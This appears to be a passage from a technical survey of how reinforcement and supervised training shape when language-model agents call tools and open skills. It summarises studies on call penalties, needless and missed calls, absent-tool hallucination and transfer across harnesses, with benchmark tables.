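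The team chose tasks on which the model seldom succeeded but often came close, and reused them over many rounds. If each of ten rounds used all 64 tasks, with eight attempts per task, the model would attempt each task 80 times. Such tasks suit group-based reinforcement because small differences between attempts can decide whether an attempt succeeds.

The team scored failed attempts by the share of a checklist they had completed, so that the model could learn even from groups in which every attempt failed. An attempt that met three of five requirements scored 0.6, and training favoured it over one that met two. Successful attempts received no extra credit because they had already met every requirement. An early call that helps meet a requirement can therefore raise an attempt's score even if the agent makes a mistake later.

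The specialist's average score rose from 26.0 to 44.2 on VitaBench, which tests agents on tasks such as deliveries and travel bookings. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies, it rose from 32.5 to 82.5. The second gain is doubtful because the original model's developers report that the model scored 81.2 on τ²-Bench, which would reduce the improvement to 1.3 points. The Agents-A1 team could not reproduce the 81.2 and suspects that the test versions differed.

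Both gains also include the supervised phase. The team trained a separate model on examples from many fields, without reinforcement, and it scored 37.3 on VitaBench, about 62% of the way from 26.0 to 44.2. Its examples differed from the specialist's, so the remaining 6.9 points don't measure the effect of reinforcement alone. The released agent, which learned from this specialist and several others, scored 38.8. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* reports task success but not call rates, so it doesn't show whether the specialist called tools more often, chose them better or handled the results better.

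### Training agents to use skills

*SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to work with skills on tasks that strong agents usually fail without the right skill and often complete with it. Each task came with the skills it needed and five distractors, three of which looked relevant but did not apply.

SkillCoach gives each run a process score with four parts. Choosing the right skills counts for 40%, following their key steps for 30%, doing the steps in the right order and passing results between them for 20%, and checking the work before finishing for 10%. A language model judges the last three from the log of the run, and an agent gets no credit for merely claiming that it completed a step.

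The score for choosing skills treats misses and needless openings alike. If $S$ is the set of skills the agent opened and $G$ the set it needed, the score is essentially

$$\frac{2\,|S \cap G|}{|S| + |G|}$$

An agent scores 1 if it opens only the one skill a task needs. Opening a distractor as well lowers the score to 0.67, and opening all six skills lowers it to 0.29. If no skill applies, the agent scores 1 for opening none and 0 otherwise. Unlike the invocation rate, this score gives no advantage to an agent that opens everything.

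Zhu and colleagues used the scores to select examples for supervised fine-tuning and did no reinforcement learning. They kept a run only if it passed the task's tests and had a process score of at least 0.95. They then trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and tested them on new types of task, again with distractors.

| Training examples | Tasks passed, 4B model | Tasks passed, 9B model |
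|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 14% |
| Runs that passed the tests | 6% | 18% |
| Runs that also had a high process score | 24% | 32% |
| As above, but ignoring whether the run followed the key steps | 10% | 16% |

The test set had 50 tasks, so each task equals two percentage points. The best 9-billion-parameter model passed 16 tasks and the one trained on all passing runs passed 9, a difference that deserves some caution with so few tasks. But the same ordering appeared in both models, which supports the paper's argument that a run can pass by trial and error and still be a bad example of how to use a skill.

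The last row is the most informative about opening skills. Zhu and colleagues required good skill selection in every version of the filter, so the training examples in this row still showed agents choosing the right skills. But without the requirement to follow the key steps, each model passed only one more task than it had before training. Examples of good selection did not help much unless they also showed the agent carrying out the instructions.

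The untrained models' results support the same conclusion. Adding the distractors cut the 4-billion-parameter model's selection score from 80 to 44, but it passed 8% of tasks in both cases. The right skills helped it so little that choosing the wrong ones hardly mattered. Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, passed 18% of the tasks with no skills and 88% with the right ones. An outcome reward would therefore give the small model little incentive to open skills, even on tasks selected because skills help. First training it to follow instructions could strengthen that incentive.

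The paper shows that this kind of training helps models pass more tasks when working in a skill library. It doesn't report how well the trained models selected skills, so it is unclear whether they missed fewer of the skills they needed. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the process score as a reward in future reinforcement learning, which would directly reward the model for opening the right skill.

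### Opening a skill or absorbing its contents

Training with skills can also make them unnecessary. Suppose a model completes 70% of a company's invoice tasks after opening the relevant skill and 20% without it. Opening the skill raises the success rate by 50 percentage points, so training reinforces opening it. After many rollouts on invoices, the model may learn the procedure and complete 70% of the tasks with or without the skill. Opening the skill then no longer helps, and even a small penalty for the extra step would train the model not to open it.

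In this case, it would be a sign of progress if the model opened the skill less often, at least until the company changed its procedure. The model would then need to open the skill again, but training would have taught it not to. A rate measured only on the training tasks cannot distinguish a model that no longer needs to open a skill from one that ignores skills it still needs.

Testing the model with and without the skills, both before and after training, would show whether it had absorbed their contents or become better at using them. It has absorbed the contents if its success without the skills catches up with its success with them, and it has become better at using them if it improves only when they are present. Testing it with unfamiliar skills would also show whether it had learned a general habit of opening them.

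SkillCoach meets part of this standard. Its test tasks belong to different families from its training tasks, so the models could not have passed them just by memorising the training procedures. But the paper does not report how the trained models perform without skills, so some of the improvement may come from the models getting better at agent tasks in general.

Research on reinforcement learning with skills often aims instead to improve the skills themselves or the model that uses them. Zhu and colleagues cite systems such as SkillRL (2026) as examples of this work. If the software in such a system finds the skill and pastes it into the prompt, training can teach the model to follow skills but gives it no practice in deciding to open them.

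### How far the comparisons isolate training

The best evidence that the choice of reward changes how often models call tools comes from ToolsRL and MENTOR, because each trained the same model on the same kind of task under different rewards and counted its calls. Accuracy rewards left tool use low in one study and reduced it in the other, while rewards aimed at the tools raised it in both. ToolsRL also varied the tasks and found that removing the upright documents changed how often the model called its tools. Countdown and TAPO give weaker evidence about the effect of reward because they compare calls before and after a single kind of training.

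These results come from a narrow range of systems. In the main experiments, all the trained models whose base model is named come from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the controlled comparisons of rewards used models of at most 8 billion parameters. The calculator study used one tool, TAPO used two and ToolsRL used six. A model can try every tool during training when there are so few, but this is much harder with hundreds of skills.

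None of the studies separately reports how often the trained model failed to call a tool that would have helped and how often it called one needlessly. A model that averages three to five calls per sample could still make many errors of both kinds.

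## Experiments in which training produced needless calls

Reinforcement training can also teach a model to call tools on questions it could answer without them. Several research groups have measured this and tried to correct it by penalizing calls. Their results are also relevant to the trade-off between making needless calls and failing to make useful ones.

### Rising calls on mathematics problems

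Zeng and colleagues count a tool call as overuse if the model already knew enough to answer correctly, or if the call gave it no new information. Running Python to add two small numbers is overuse, and so is using a weather tool on a history question.

Researchers gave 16 models the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, first without tools. They counted a problem as simple for a model if it solved the problem in at least half of eight attempts. With Python available, four models trained with reinforcement learning to use tools averaged 1.42 calls per simple problem, compared with 0.86 for six general open models and 0.53 for six leading models. But one model, ReTool-32B, accounts for nearly all of the gap between the first two groups. It averaged 3.09 calls per simple problem, while the other three averaged 0.87, almost the same as the six general open models.

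The training curves are better evidence because they follow the same model over time. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B first on example solutions and then by reinforcement with an outcome reward. During reinforcement, the model's tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem on AIME, a hard American high school math competition.

To show that this was more than the problems required, they estimated an upper bound on reasonable use, called tool@1024. They had the model attempt each problem 1,024 times before reinforcement training, found the largest number of calls in a correct attempt at each problem, and averaged these numbers. The reinforced models consistently exceeded this bound. The bound is high for the earlier model because it is based on the correct attempts that used the most calls. But the reinforced model also solves problems that the earlier one rarely solved, and those may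 need more calls.

A more convincing test is to reduce the number of calls and see whether accuracy falls. Zeng and colleagues continued the training with a penalty of 0.05 per call on correct answers. The table gives calls per problem, then accuracy.

| Model and test | Before training | Outcome reward | Penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 1.5 / 60.7% | 2.2 / 92.3% | 0.3 / 92.4% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 1.4 / 10.4% | 4.5 / 40.0% | 2.3 / 35.8% |
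| 7B, AIME 2025 | 1.5 / 2.9% | 8.6 / 23.3% | 2.5 / 24.2% |
| 32B, GSM8K | 1.0 / 91.4% | 0.5 / 94.1% | 0.1 / 94.9% |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 1.4 / 23.3% | 3.2 / 56.9% | 1.5 / 59.2% |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 1.4 / 15.0% | 4.1 / 54.7% | 1.7 / 53.3% |

The smaller model stopped making nearly all its calls on GSM8K without losing accuracy, so those calls were needless. On AIME 2024 its accuracy fell by about four points, but that test has only 30 problems.

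The larger model, by contrast, made half as many calls on the easy problems and more than twice as many on the hard ones after training with the outcome reward alone. It became more selective without any penalty, so rewarding only the answer does not always lead to needless calls. The smaller model looks more like the earlier mixture example, in which a model that cannot tell tasks apart learns to make calls on all of them.

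### Whether models misjudge what they know

To study why models make needless calls, Zeng and colleagues also had each model attempt every problem 1,024 times without tools, and used its share of correct answers as a measure of what it knew. The same models made needless calls on some problems and too few on others. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it nearly always solved without tools, but both it and Gemini 3 often made no call on problems they almost never solved without them.

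One proposed explanation is a "knowledge epistemic illusion", in which a model underrates its knowledge on easy problems and wrongly believes it has solved hard ones. This is plausible, but call counts can't establish it. When calls carry no penalty, even a model that knows its limits perfectly has no reason to avoid them on easy problems. Missed calls on hard problems are better evidence of misjudgement, because the model could have gained from making them.

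The proposed remedy uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which gives the model two answers to the same question and trains it to favour one over the other. The preferred answer was correct and used at most about one call, while the other used many. Qwen3-8B made 22.7% fewer calls after this training, and its average accuracy rose by about 1%. ReTool-32B made 82.8% fewer, and its average accuracy rose by about 3%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 43.3% to 33.3% on AIME 2024 but rose from 26.7% to 33.3% on AIME 2025. Every pair favoured the answer with fewer calls, so the training data had no examples of the model failing to make a call it should have made.

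### Calling tools that are absent or unsuitable

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested whether models can recognise that they lack the right tool. They wrote requests that each required a particular tool, such as a request for the current time in a named village, and withheld that tool. Some prompts offered no tools, and others offered only an unsuitable one, such as a calculator for a weather question. The model failed if it invented a tool or used the unsuitable one instead of admitting that it couldn't help.

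| Qwen2.5-7B | Failures, no tool | Failures, unsuitable tool | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement, no reasoning step | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reinforcement, reasoning before each call | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the reasoning step. The two reinforcement runs used the same data and reward, but the one with reasoning also learned the tool tasks much better, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of learning more. Two other results support their explanation. Reinforcement training on GSM8K, which involves no tools, also raised both failure rates. Turning on Qwen3-8B's built-in thinking mode, with no further training, raised its failure rate with unsuitable tools from 36.2% to 56.8%.

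Instructing the model not to use tools missing from the prompt lowered the first failure rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. DPO worked better, but the model's score on ordinary tool use fell from 0.45 to 0.34, even though the training pairs included cases where the right tool was available and the preferred answer called it.

### What a price per call does

*Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced OTC, which multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that depends on the number of tool calls. The version for GRPO compares the number of calls in each attempt with the fewest in any correct attempt at the same question. If the fewest is one, a correct answer keeps 87% of its reward with two calls and 71% with three. A wrong answer earns nothing, however few calls the model makes.

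Another version uses PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't compare groups of attempts, and applies the same search penalty to every question. It cut a 7-billion-parameter model's searches on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, from 3.28 to 1.04 per question, while accuracy stayed at about 45%. A 3-billion-parameter model went from 1.74 searches per question to 1.01, and its accuracy fell from 40.3% to 35.5%.

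Similar overall accuracy can also hide losses on individual questions. The larger model answered 6.5% of the questions correctly only when trained with a penalty for searching, and 6.9% only when trained without one. It may have missed some of that 6.9% because the penalty led it to skip searches it needed, although any two training runs would disagree on some questions.

OTC cut tool calls further in *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which used it to train Qwen3.5 models on long research questions. After 300 steps, the 27-billion-parameter model had almost stopped calling tools, averaging 0.01 calls per rollout. OTC's standard gets stricter as successful attempts get shorter, and once no attempt in a group calls a tool, comparing the attempts can't teach the model to call tools again.

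The 4-billion-parameter model didn't collapse in this way, but its success rate fell along with its number of calls. On 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, it made 1.51 calls per question and had a success rate of 52.0%, compared with 3.09 calls and 66.0% for the untrained model. A loss that large suggests that it had dropped searches it needed. *AdaTIR* (2026) also reports accuracy losses under OTC, in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while its own penalty on calls, which varies with difficulty, cut calls by 44.4% on AIME 2024 and raised accuracy.

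Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Act Wisely* that no penalty for tool calls works well if GRPO adds it to the reward for correctness. A high penalty discourages calls on hard questions that need them, and a low one has little effect because the reward differences between right and wrong answers are much larger. The second point applies only to groups that contain both right and wrong answers, since GRPO magnifies even a tiny penalty when every answer is right.

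One alternative to standard GRPO computes a separate advantage for using fewer calls, comparing only correct attempts with each other. In one comparison, a model trained this way to answer questions about images used tools 2% of the time, compared with 98% under standard GRPO, and was more accurate. Since the model could pass these tests with so few calls, the tests rarely required a tool, and they are weak evidence of whether it would still call one when it had to.

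### Charging only when the model can manage alone

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, object that a uniform penalty on tool calls treats useful and needless calls alike. Distinguishing them requires evidence of what the model can do without tools, and ordinary rollouts provide little because few avoid tools altogether. Their method, EAPO, produces this evidence by running at least two of the 16 rollouts for each question with the tools disabled and a prompt that forbids their use.

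EAPO then multiplies the reward for a correct answer by

$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-(k-k_{\min})}$$

where $d$ is the share of rollouts that failed, $k$ is the number of calls in this rollout, and $k_{\min}$ is the fewest calls in any correct one. If a tool-free rollout succeeded, $k_{\min}$ is zero and every call costs something. An answer with one call then keeps 41% of its reward if 15 of the 16 rollouts succeeded, but 92% if only two did. If all the tool-free rollouts failed and the shortest correct rollout made one call, a single call costs nothing.

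Across nine tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.27% higher with EAPO than with GRPO and made 18.33% fewer calls. The paper's introduction rounds these figures to 10% and 20%. The average score rose by about four points, from 54 to 58. The entire reduction in calls came from questions that required searching, where they fell from 2.87 to 2.08. On mathematics, they rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99.

After EAPO training, the model made 1.01 tool calls per problem on GSM8K and solved 92.0% of the problems. The original model had solved 90.2% without tools, so most of those calls must have been needless. This may be because the tool-free rollouts in training come with a prompt forbidding tools, so the model may learn to do without them only when told to.

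The formulas also imply very different prices. Suppose one call always produces the right answer. Going by average reward, each method favours answering unaided once the model's own success rate passes a threshold:

| Method | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues' penalty (+1 for right, −1 for wrong, 0.05 off per call) | 97.5% |
| OTC for search, once an unaided attempt has succeeded | 87% |
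| EAPO | 53–61%, depending on how often the model already calls |

Above the threshold, the reward favours skipping the call even though the tool would still help. Under EAPO, a model that is right 70% of the time without the tool would learn to skip a call that would make it right every time. EAPO lowers the penalty for calls on questions where many rollouts fail, but not on questions where most rollouts succeed because they use the tool.

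Ye and colleagues tried to avoid this by fixing a budget for each training task in advance. A judge model reduced a known successful run to its essential steps, and the number of steps became the budget. The reward penalized calls relative to that budget, counted repeated calls twice and added a penalty for evidence the agent never found. The model also learned two effort settings, selected by a tag in the prompt, with a larger penalty for calls at the low setting.

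On GAIA, a test of long tasks with several tools, the low setting cut the 9-billion-parameter model's calls from 8.26 to 3.42 per task, while its success rate stayed at about 40%. With the high setting, the model made 4.44 calls per task and its success rate was 43.8%. More than half of the low setting's reduction in calls came from runs that had previously hit the 20-call limit, and nearly all of those runs had failed.

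According to a judge model, however, 21% of the calls removed at the low setting were necessary. The loss didn't show in GAIA's success rate, but on four sets of shorter questions the same model did worse at both settings. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and 70.4% at high. The 4- and 27-billion-parameter models showed no significant losses on these sets.

### Measuring both errors

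*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checked each step of a search agent's work for needless and missed searches. A search counted as needless if the model gave an equivalent answer to the same query without a search engine. If the agent relied on its own knowledge, another model checked the step, and a mistake counted as a missed search. The reward included a bonus based on the share of steps with neither error, given only when the final answer was correct and in the right format.

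This lowered needless searches from over 27% of searches in earlier systems to 2.3%. Missed searches also fell, to as low as 29.0% of the steps without a search. A reward based on individual decisions can thus reduce both errors, which a penalty on the number of calls cannot do directly.

The 29% is a share of the steps without a search, not of the steps that needed one, so it isn't a miss rate in the sense used so far. In the first section's invented table, the equivalent figure is 10 of 60, or 17%, while the miss rate is 25%. Some of the mistakes may also be errors of logic that no search would have fixed.

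Of these training methods, only HiPRAG was evaluated with a separate rate for each error. Ye and colleagues came closest among the others by checking how many of the removed calls were necessary. Zeng and colleagues broke down their results by the model's success without tools, which shows where both errors occur but doesn't give a rate for either. The tests of EAPO and of Yan and colleagues' method measured only accuracy and the number of calls.

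### When an extra call is worth making

Some of the calls that these methods remove may be worth keeping. If a call costs one cent and a wrong answer costs ten dollars, the call breaks even when it raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. Checking an answer the model already has may therefore be sensible in accounting work, even if it looks wasteful on a benchmark.

Ye and colleagues' analysis of 221 GAIA runs by Qwen3.5 models gives this argument some support. They found removable calls in 82.8% of the runs. The most common kind was the least harmful. These calls added nothing new, and included checks of results the agent had already confirmed. Near-identical repeated calls and useful leads that the agent never followed were more often associated with wrong answers.

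The argument fails when calling a tool makes the answer worse. Zeng and colleagues found that access to Python lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 96.4% to 79.7% on GSM8K problems that were simple for the model. They chose problems it had already solved without tools, so part of the drop is an artefact of that selection. But when preference training cut ReTool-32B's calls on GSM8K from 2.5 to 0.5 per problem, its accuracy rose from 87.3% to 94.2%. That training used correct answers to similar problems, which may account for some of the gain. If the calls caused some of the errors, there is more reason to make fewer calls when errors matter more.

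## Whether trained habits carry over to unfamiliar tools

Most of the models in these experiments were trained and tested with the same few tools. A company that writes its own booking function, or its own skill for processing invoices, needs a model that can use something it has never seen. The tool may do a new kind of job, do a familiar job under a different name, or run in a harness that presents everything differently. Developers have varied jobs, names and harnesses in training, but not always in a way that shows what effect this had.

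### Practising on more kinds of tools

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using an agent to build 1,827 artificial training environments, such as a database of hotels and restaurants. The agent wrote functions for querying each environment, then created tasks that a model could solve only through those functions, like planning a three-day trip within a budget. DeepSeek kept the 4,417 tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, so that every task offered some chance of a success to reinforce. These were only about 5% of the agent tasks in the full training mix, and most of the others involved search or code.

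DeepSeek tested what the artificial tasks contributed by taking a model that had finished supervised training and training it with reinforcement learning on those tasks alone. Its scores rose substantially on τ²-Bench and on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, two tests that connect models to real services. None of the tools in these tests had appeared in the reinforcement training. Because DeepSeek compared the same model before and after this training, the result is good evidence that practice on some tools can help with others.

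The report's comparison with training on only search and code is weaker evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement training on agent tasks covered only those two areas, showed no improvement on the same tests. But it is a separate release with its own training history, so other differences could explain the result.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DIVE*, ran a more controlled comparison between adding kinds of tools and adding data. They collected 373 working tools for web search, running code, finance, biology, medicine and academic research. They ran the tools first and then wrote questions that the results could answer, so every task was solvable. In one set of runs, they kept the supervised data at 12,000 examples and widened the tools from one specialist field to four. In another, they kept to web search and browsing and increased the data from 12,000 to 48,000 examples.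 The wider mix did better on unfamiliar tests with a quarter of the data. The new fields also brought new topics, which may explain some of the benefit.

Another comparison separated the effect of new tools from that of new combinations of old ones. Both versions started with finance and grew to 48,000 examples. Adding new combinations of the same finance tools helped for a while, but the gains then levelled off. Adding tools from other fields gave faster gains that lasted longer.

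Narrow training could also make a model worse at using other tools. Several of the same researchers had earlier helped to train WebExplorer-8B for web research, starting from the same base model. It scored more than twice as high as the base model on GAIA, but mostly did worse than the base model on tests with specialised tools.

| Test | Base model | WebExplorer-8B | DIVE, supervised | DIVE, then reinforcement |
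|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial filings | 2.0 | 4.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 |
| Medical records | 38.4 | 17.8 | 50.2 | 57.3 |
| Fixing software | 10.8 | 7.0 | 13.2 | 18.3 |
| Mixed office and web services | 0.9 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 8.3 |

DIVE's training fields included finance and medicine, but the tools in these tests were new. The tests in the last two rows are further from the training data, and the gains on them are smaller.

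Reinforcement training raised the average score by 4.6 points over supervised training when the data covered one field, and by 5.6 points when it covered four. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement amplifies the benefit of varied data. However, the number of reinforcement tasks also grew from 800 to 3,200, so the extra point could equally come from training on more tasks.

Reinforcement can also reduce transfer. In *WEFT*, Mao, He and colleagues (2026) generated more than 64,000 artificial tools and trained Qwen3 models on long workflows that combined them. Reinforcement lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's result on τ²-Bench from 59.7 to 56.6 when the whole workflow received one score, but raised it to 62.3 when each subtask was scored separately. The 14-billion-parameter model's result fell from 64.0 to 63.2 with a single score and rose to 67.6 with separate scores.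 With a single score, a sound early tool call can lose credit because of a much later mistake, and the model may learn less about what each tool is good for.

### The same tool under another name

Changing only a tool's name and arguments is a stricter test of what a model has learned. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, using ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. During training, the model went to a drawer by writing `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`. One test version renamed this call to `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`. A harder version merged the 13 tools into five, so the same action became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. The prompt described the new tools, and a call in the old form returned an error.

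How well models adapted to the merged tools depended on the harness used in training. The plainest harness described each tool in a single line. Richer ones also listed the tools that would work at each step, and the richest explained each tool more fully and noted what the agent was carrying. On the original tools, models trained with the plainest harness did about as well as those trained with one of the richer ones. With the merged tools, their success fell drastically, while models trained with more information adapted better. Adding the information only after training worked less well than providing it throughout.

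The models from the plain harness had plausibly learned to write `Go` in certain situations without relying much on its definition. A test on the training tools could not reveal this. However, the richer harnesses had an advantage that real ones often lack, because the simulator could compute which tools would work at each step. The open models that Kim and colleagues used were also among the smaller ones in the Qwen2.5 family, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

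Developers of larger models try to prevent this kind of dependence by varying the format of tools during training. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model from Alibaba that was trained on tool definitions and calls written in JSON, XML, Python, TypeScript and ordinary prose. When the Qwen team increased the number of formats while keeping the amount of data and the training settings the same, scores rose on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. This isolates the effect of variety, but bug-fixing scores only indirectly measure how well a model handles a format it has never seen.

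The team also tested directly whether models from 2025 and early 2026 could follow the call formats of five popular coding harnesses. The results were uneven.

| Model | Lowest of five | Highest of five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.0% | 84.0% | 49.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 100.0% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 83.0% | 98.0% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% |

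GLM-4.7 made no correct tool calls in one harness but no errors in another, so a general inability to call tools cannot explain its failures in the first. Qwen was trained on data from many harnesses of this kind, so its high score may partly reflect familiarity.

Training on varied formats does not remove such errors entirely. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes training with all nine combinations of three definition formats and three call formats. The model still sometimes wrote `date_of_birth` where a tool required `dob`, which a person would understand but the software will reject. Fixing the bug raised accuracy on single-exchange calls from 74.65% to 76.98% in one evaluation run.

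### Training in more than one harness

A harness sets the format of tool calls and the standing instructions, controls how much of a tool's output the model sees, and shortens the history when it gets too long. According to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a model trained in a single harness may come to depend on details like the order of past messages. KAT-Coder's developers therefore used several harnesses during reinforcement training.

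Other developers describe similar choices. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says the team added 1.3 billion tokens of sessions from outside harnesses to the supervised data, and that this variety improved generalisation in internal evaluations. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a reinforcement system that can train a model through any agent software because both use a common interface. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Moonshot varied the harness when training Kimi K3. These accounts suggest that the industry takes the problem seriously, but measuring how much the variety helps requires an experiment in which only the harness changes.

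In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) divided a harness into five parts: the system prompt, the tool interface, the feedback from the environment, the handling of past context, and the order of work. Each part had three versions, giving 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. They chose 18 for training so that each version of a part appeared exactly twice with each version of every other part. They trained a control model on the same tasks in one harness.

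The most demanding test used Claude Code, which neither model had used in training. The table gives the average success rate across three sets of office and computer tasks.

| Model and algorithm | Before training | One harness | 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GRPO | 24.5% | 28.6% | 37.2% |
| 4B, PPO | 24.5% | 32.7% | 35.2% |
| 30B, GRPO | 32.0% | 35.4% | 41.2% |
| 30B, PPO | 32.0% | 36.4% | 42.6% |

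Training in one harness carried over to some extent, and training in 18 carried over better in every comparison. The benefit ranged from 2.5 to 8.6 points. On one set of tasks, the small model trained with GRPO in a single harness did slightly worse under Claude Code than it had before any training. Since all five parts of the harness varied together, the results don't show how much of the benefit came from varying the tool interface.

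Le and colleagues found almost no benefit in a different setting. They trained Qwen3-8B on coding sessions they had collected from four harnesses. The average success rate in those harnesses rose by 0.5 or 0.8 percentage points over the supervised model they started from, depending on how they normalised the rewards. In a fifth, unseen harness, the change was between −0.03 and +0.13 points, indistinguishable from zero.

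The two results are compatible. Le and colleagues' models solved only about 6% of the test tasks, and just 183 training tasks had both successes and failures to learn from. Bai and colleagues used 13,500 tasks and let the model generate new attempts as it improved. Le and colleagues also did not train a comparison model in a single harness, so their experiment measures the effect of reinforcement but not of harness variety.

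Within one harness, the models searched, edited and ran tests about as often after reinforcement training as before it. Moving the same model to another harness changed these frequencies far more. If this holds for stronger models, comparing how often two models call their tools means little unless both ran in the same harness.

In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained one model in both Claude Code and OpenClaw, a harness for personal assistants, and compared it with models trained in only one of them. With the same number of rollouts per step, the mixed model matched or slightly beat each single-harness model in that model's own harness. Splitting the practice apparently did not hurt performance, but the experiment did not include a third, unfamiliar harness. Mao and colleagues kept the set of tasks fixed and added sessions from two more harnesses to the training data. This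 raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score from 32.4% to 46.0% on a test that uses many different services, and from 13.7% to 26.5% on a test of business workflows. Each harness may also have supplied extra examples, so part of the gain may come from more data.

### Whether the decision to call carries over

Almost all of these studies measure only whether the agent completes its task, which doesn't show how well it decides when to call an unfamiliar tool.

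One test used by Mao and colleagues, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), does separate the decision whether to call a tool from the rest of tool use. It includes some questions for which one of the supplied functions is relevant and others for which none is. A model passes the first kind by making a call and the second by not making one, so failures correspond roughly to missed calls and needless calls. EnvScaler and Agent-World are models that other groups trained on large numbers of artificial tools.

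| Model | Calls when a tool is relevant | Refrains when none is |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.3% | 77.2% |
| EnvScaler-8B | 93.8% | 74.6% |
| Agent-World-8B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| WEFT-8B | 81.3% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.3% | 79.4% |
| Agent-World-14B | 93.8% | 81.0% |
| WEFT-14B | 62.5% | 84.8% |

The Agent-World models made fewer needless calls and missed fewer relevant tools than the released Qwen models. WEFT-8B made more needless calls than Qwen3-8B and missed at least as many relevant tools. WEFT-14B made fewer needless calls than the Qwen model of the same size but apparently missed more relevant tools. All four trained models had much higher overall BFCL scores than the Qwen models of the same size, so the overall score is a poor guide to how well a model decides when to call a tool.

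The first column deserves little weight because its values move in steps of 6.25 points, which suggests it covers only 16 questions. The fall from 81.3% to 62.5% would then be a difference of three questions. The second column is based on far more questions. Both WEFT models also scored at least 11 points below the released Qwen models on ordinary single-exchange calls, although they were much better at long tasks. Training on a wide range of tools evidently doesn't improve every part of tool use at once, and whether it makes a model more or less likely to call a tool may depend on the details of the training.

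### Extra fields in an edit tool

A case from everyday use suggests that more training can also make a model worse at using someone else's tool. In *Better Models* (July 2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher described a fault in Pi, a coding agent that can run on Claude. Pi's edit tool takes a file path and a list of replacements, each with exactly two fields, `oldText` and `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added an extra field, such as `requireUnique`, `matchCase` or `oldText2`, and Pi rejected the call. Older Claude models did not do this.

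In the failed calls that Ronacher inspected, the model got the edit right, with both real fields correct to the last character, but then added meaningless extra fields at the end. The names of these extra fields followed no stable pattern, and he counted more than a dozen over repeated trials.

A fresh request to edit a file did not trigger the fault. It appeared only in some longer sessions, in which the model had read files and diagnosed a problem before writing an edit of several lines. When Ronacher continued one user's session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's calls failed. Removing the model's earlier thinking from the history halved that rate. Turning on strict schema enforcement, which stops the model from writing a field that the tool doesn't define, eliminated the fault in his runs.

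Ronacher's main hypothesis is that models invent fields for Pi's tool because they were trained with Claude Code's edit tool or a similar one. Claude Code's tool takes an old string, a new string, and an optional flag for replacing every occurrence. He read the program's compressed code and found that it tolerates many mistakes. It accepts several alternative names for the same argument, repairs broken characters, and silently discards fields it doesn't recognise. If Anthropic reinforces its models in this harness or something like it, a call with a stray field still edits the file and earns the reward. The model also gets more practice with this form of edit. It may learn to add an optional field after the two strings, and make up a name for it when Pi's tool offers none.

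### Explaining the extra fields

Ronacher's hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that the harness tolerates stray fields. If it discards them, adding one doesn't affect the reward, so training neither encourages nor discourages the habit. This can explain why training didn't remove the habit, but not why newer models have it and older ones don't. To explain that difference, Ronacher needs the second claim, that training has strengthened a bias toward a particular tool shape.

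A harness that rejects such calls might not discourage them much either, because the model sees an error and tries again. If 20% of calls fail and each retry is independent, an edit takes 1.25 calls on average, and three failures in a row happen less than 1% of the time. The file almost always ends up correct, so invalid calls would hardly change an outcome reward. A developer who wants valid calls may have to reward them separately. The Qwen team did so by penalising the specific tokens of an invalid call, as *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* explains.

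The claim about tool shape has some support. It fits Anthropic's statement that Claude calls the company's tool definitions more reliably than a developer's, and Kim and colleagues' experiment with renamed tools shows that reinforcement can tie a small model to the calls it practised. But nobody outside Anthropic can check which harness, tools or rewards it used for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and Ronacher presents his account as a hypothesis.

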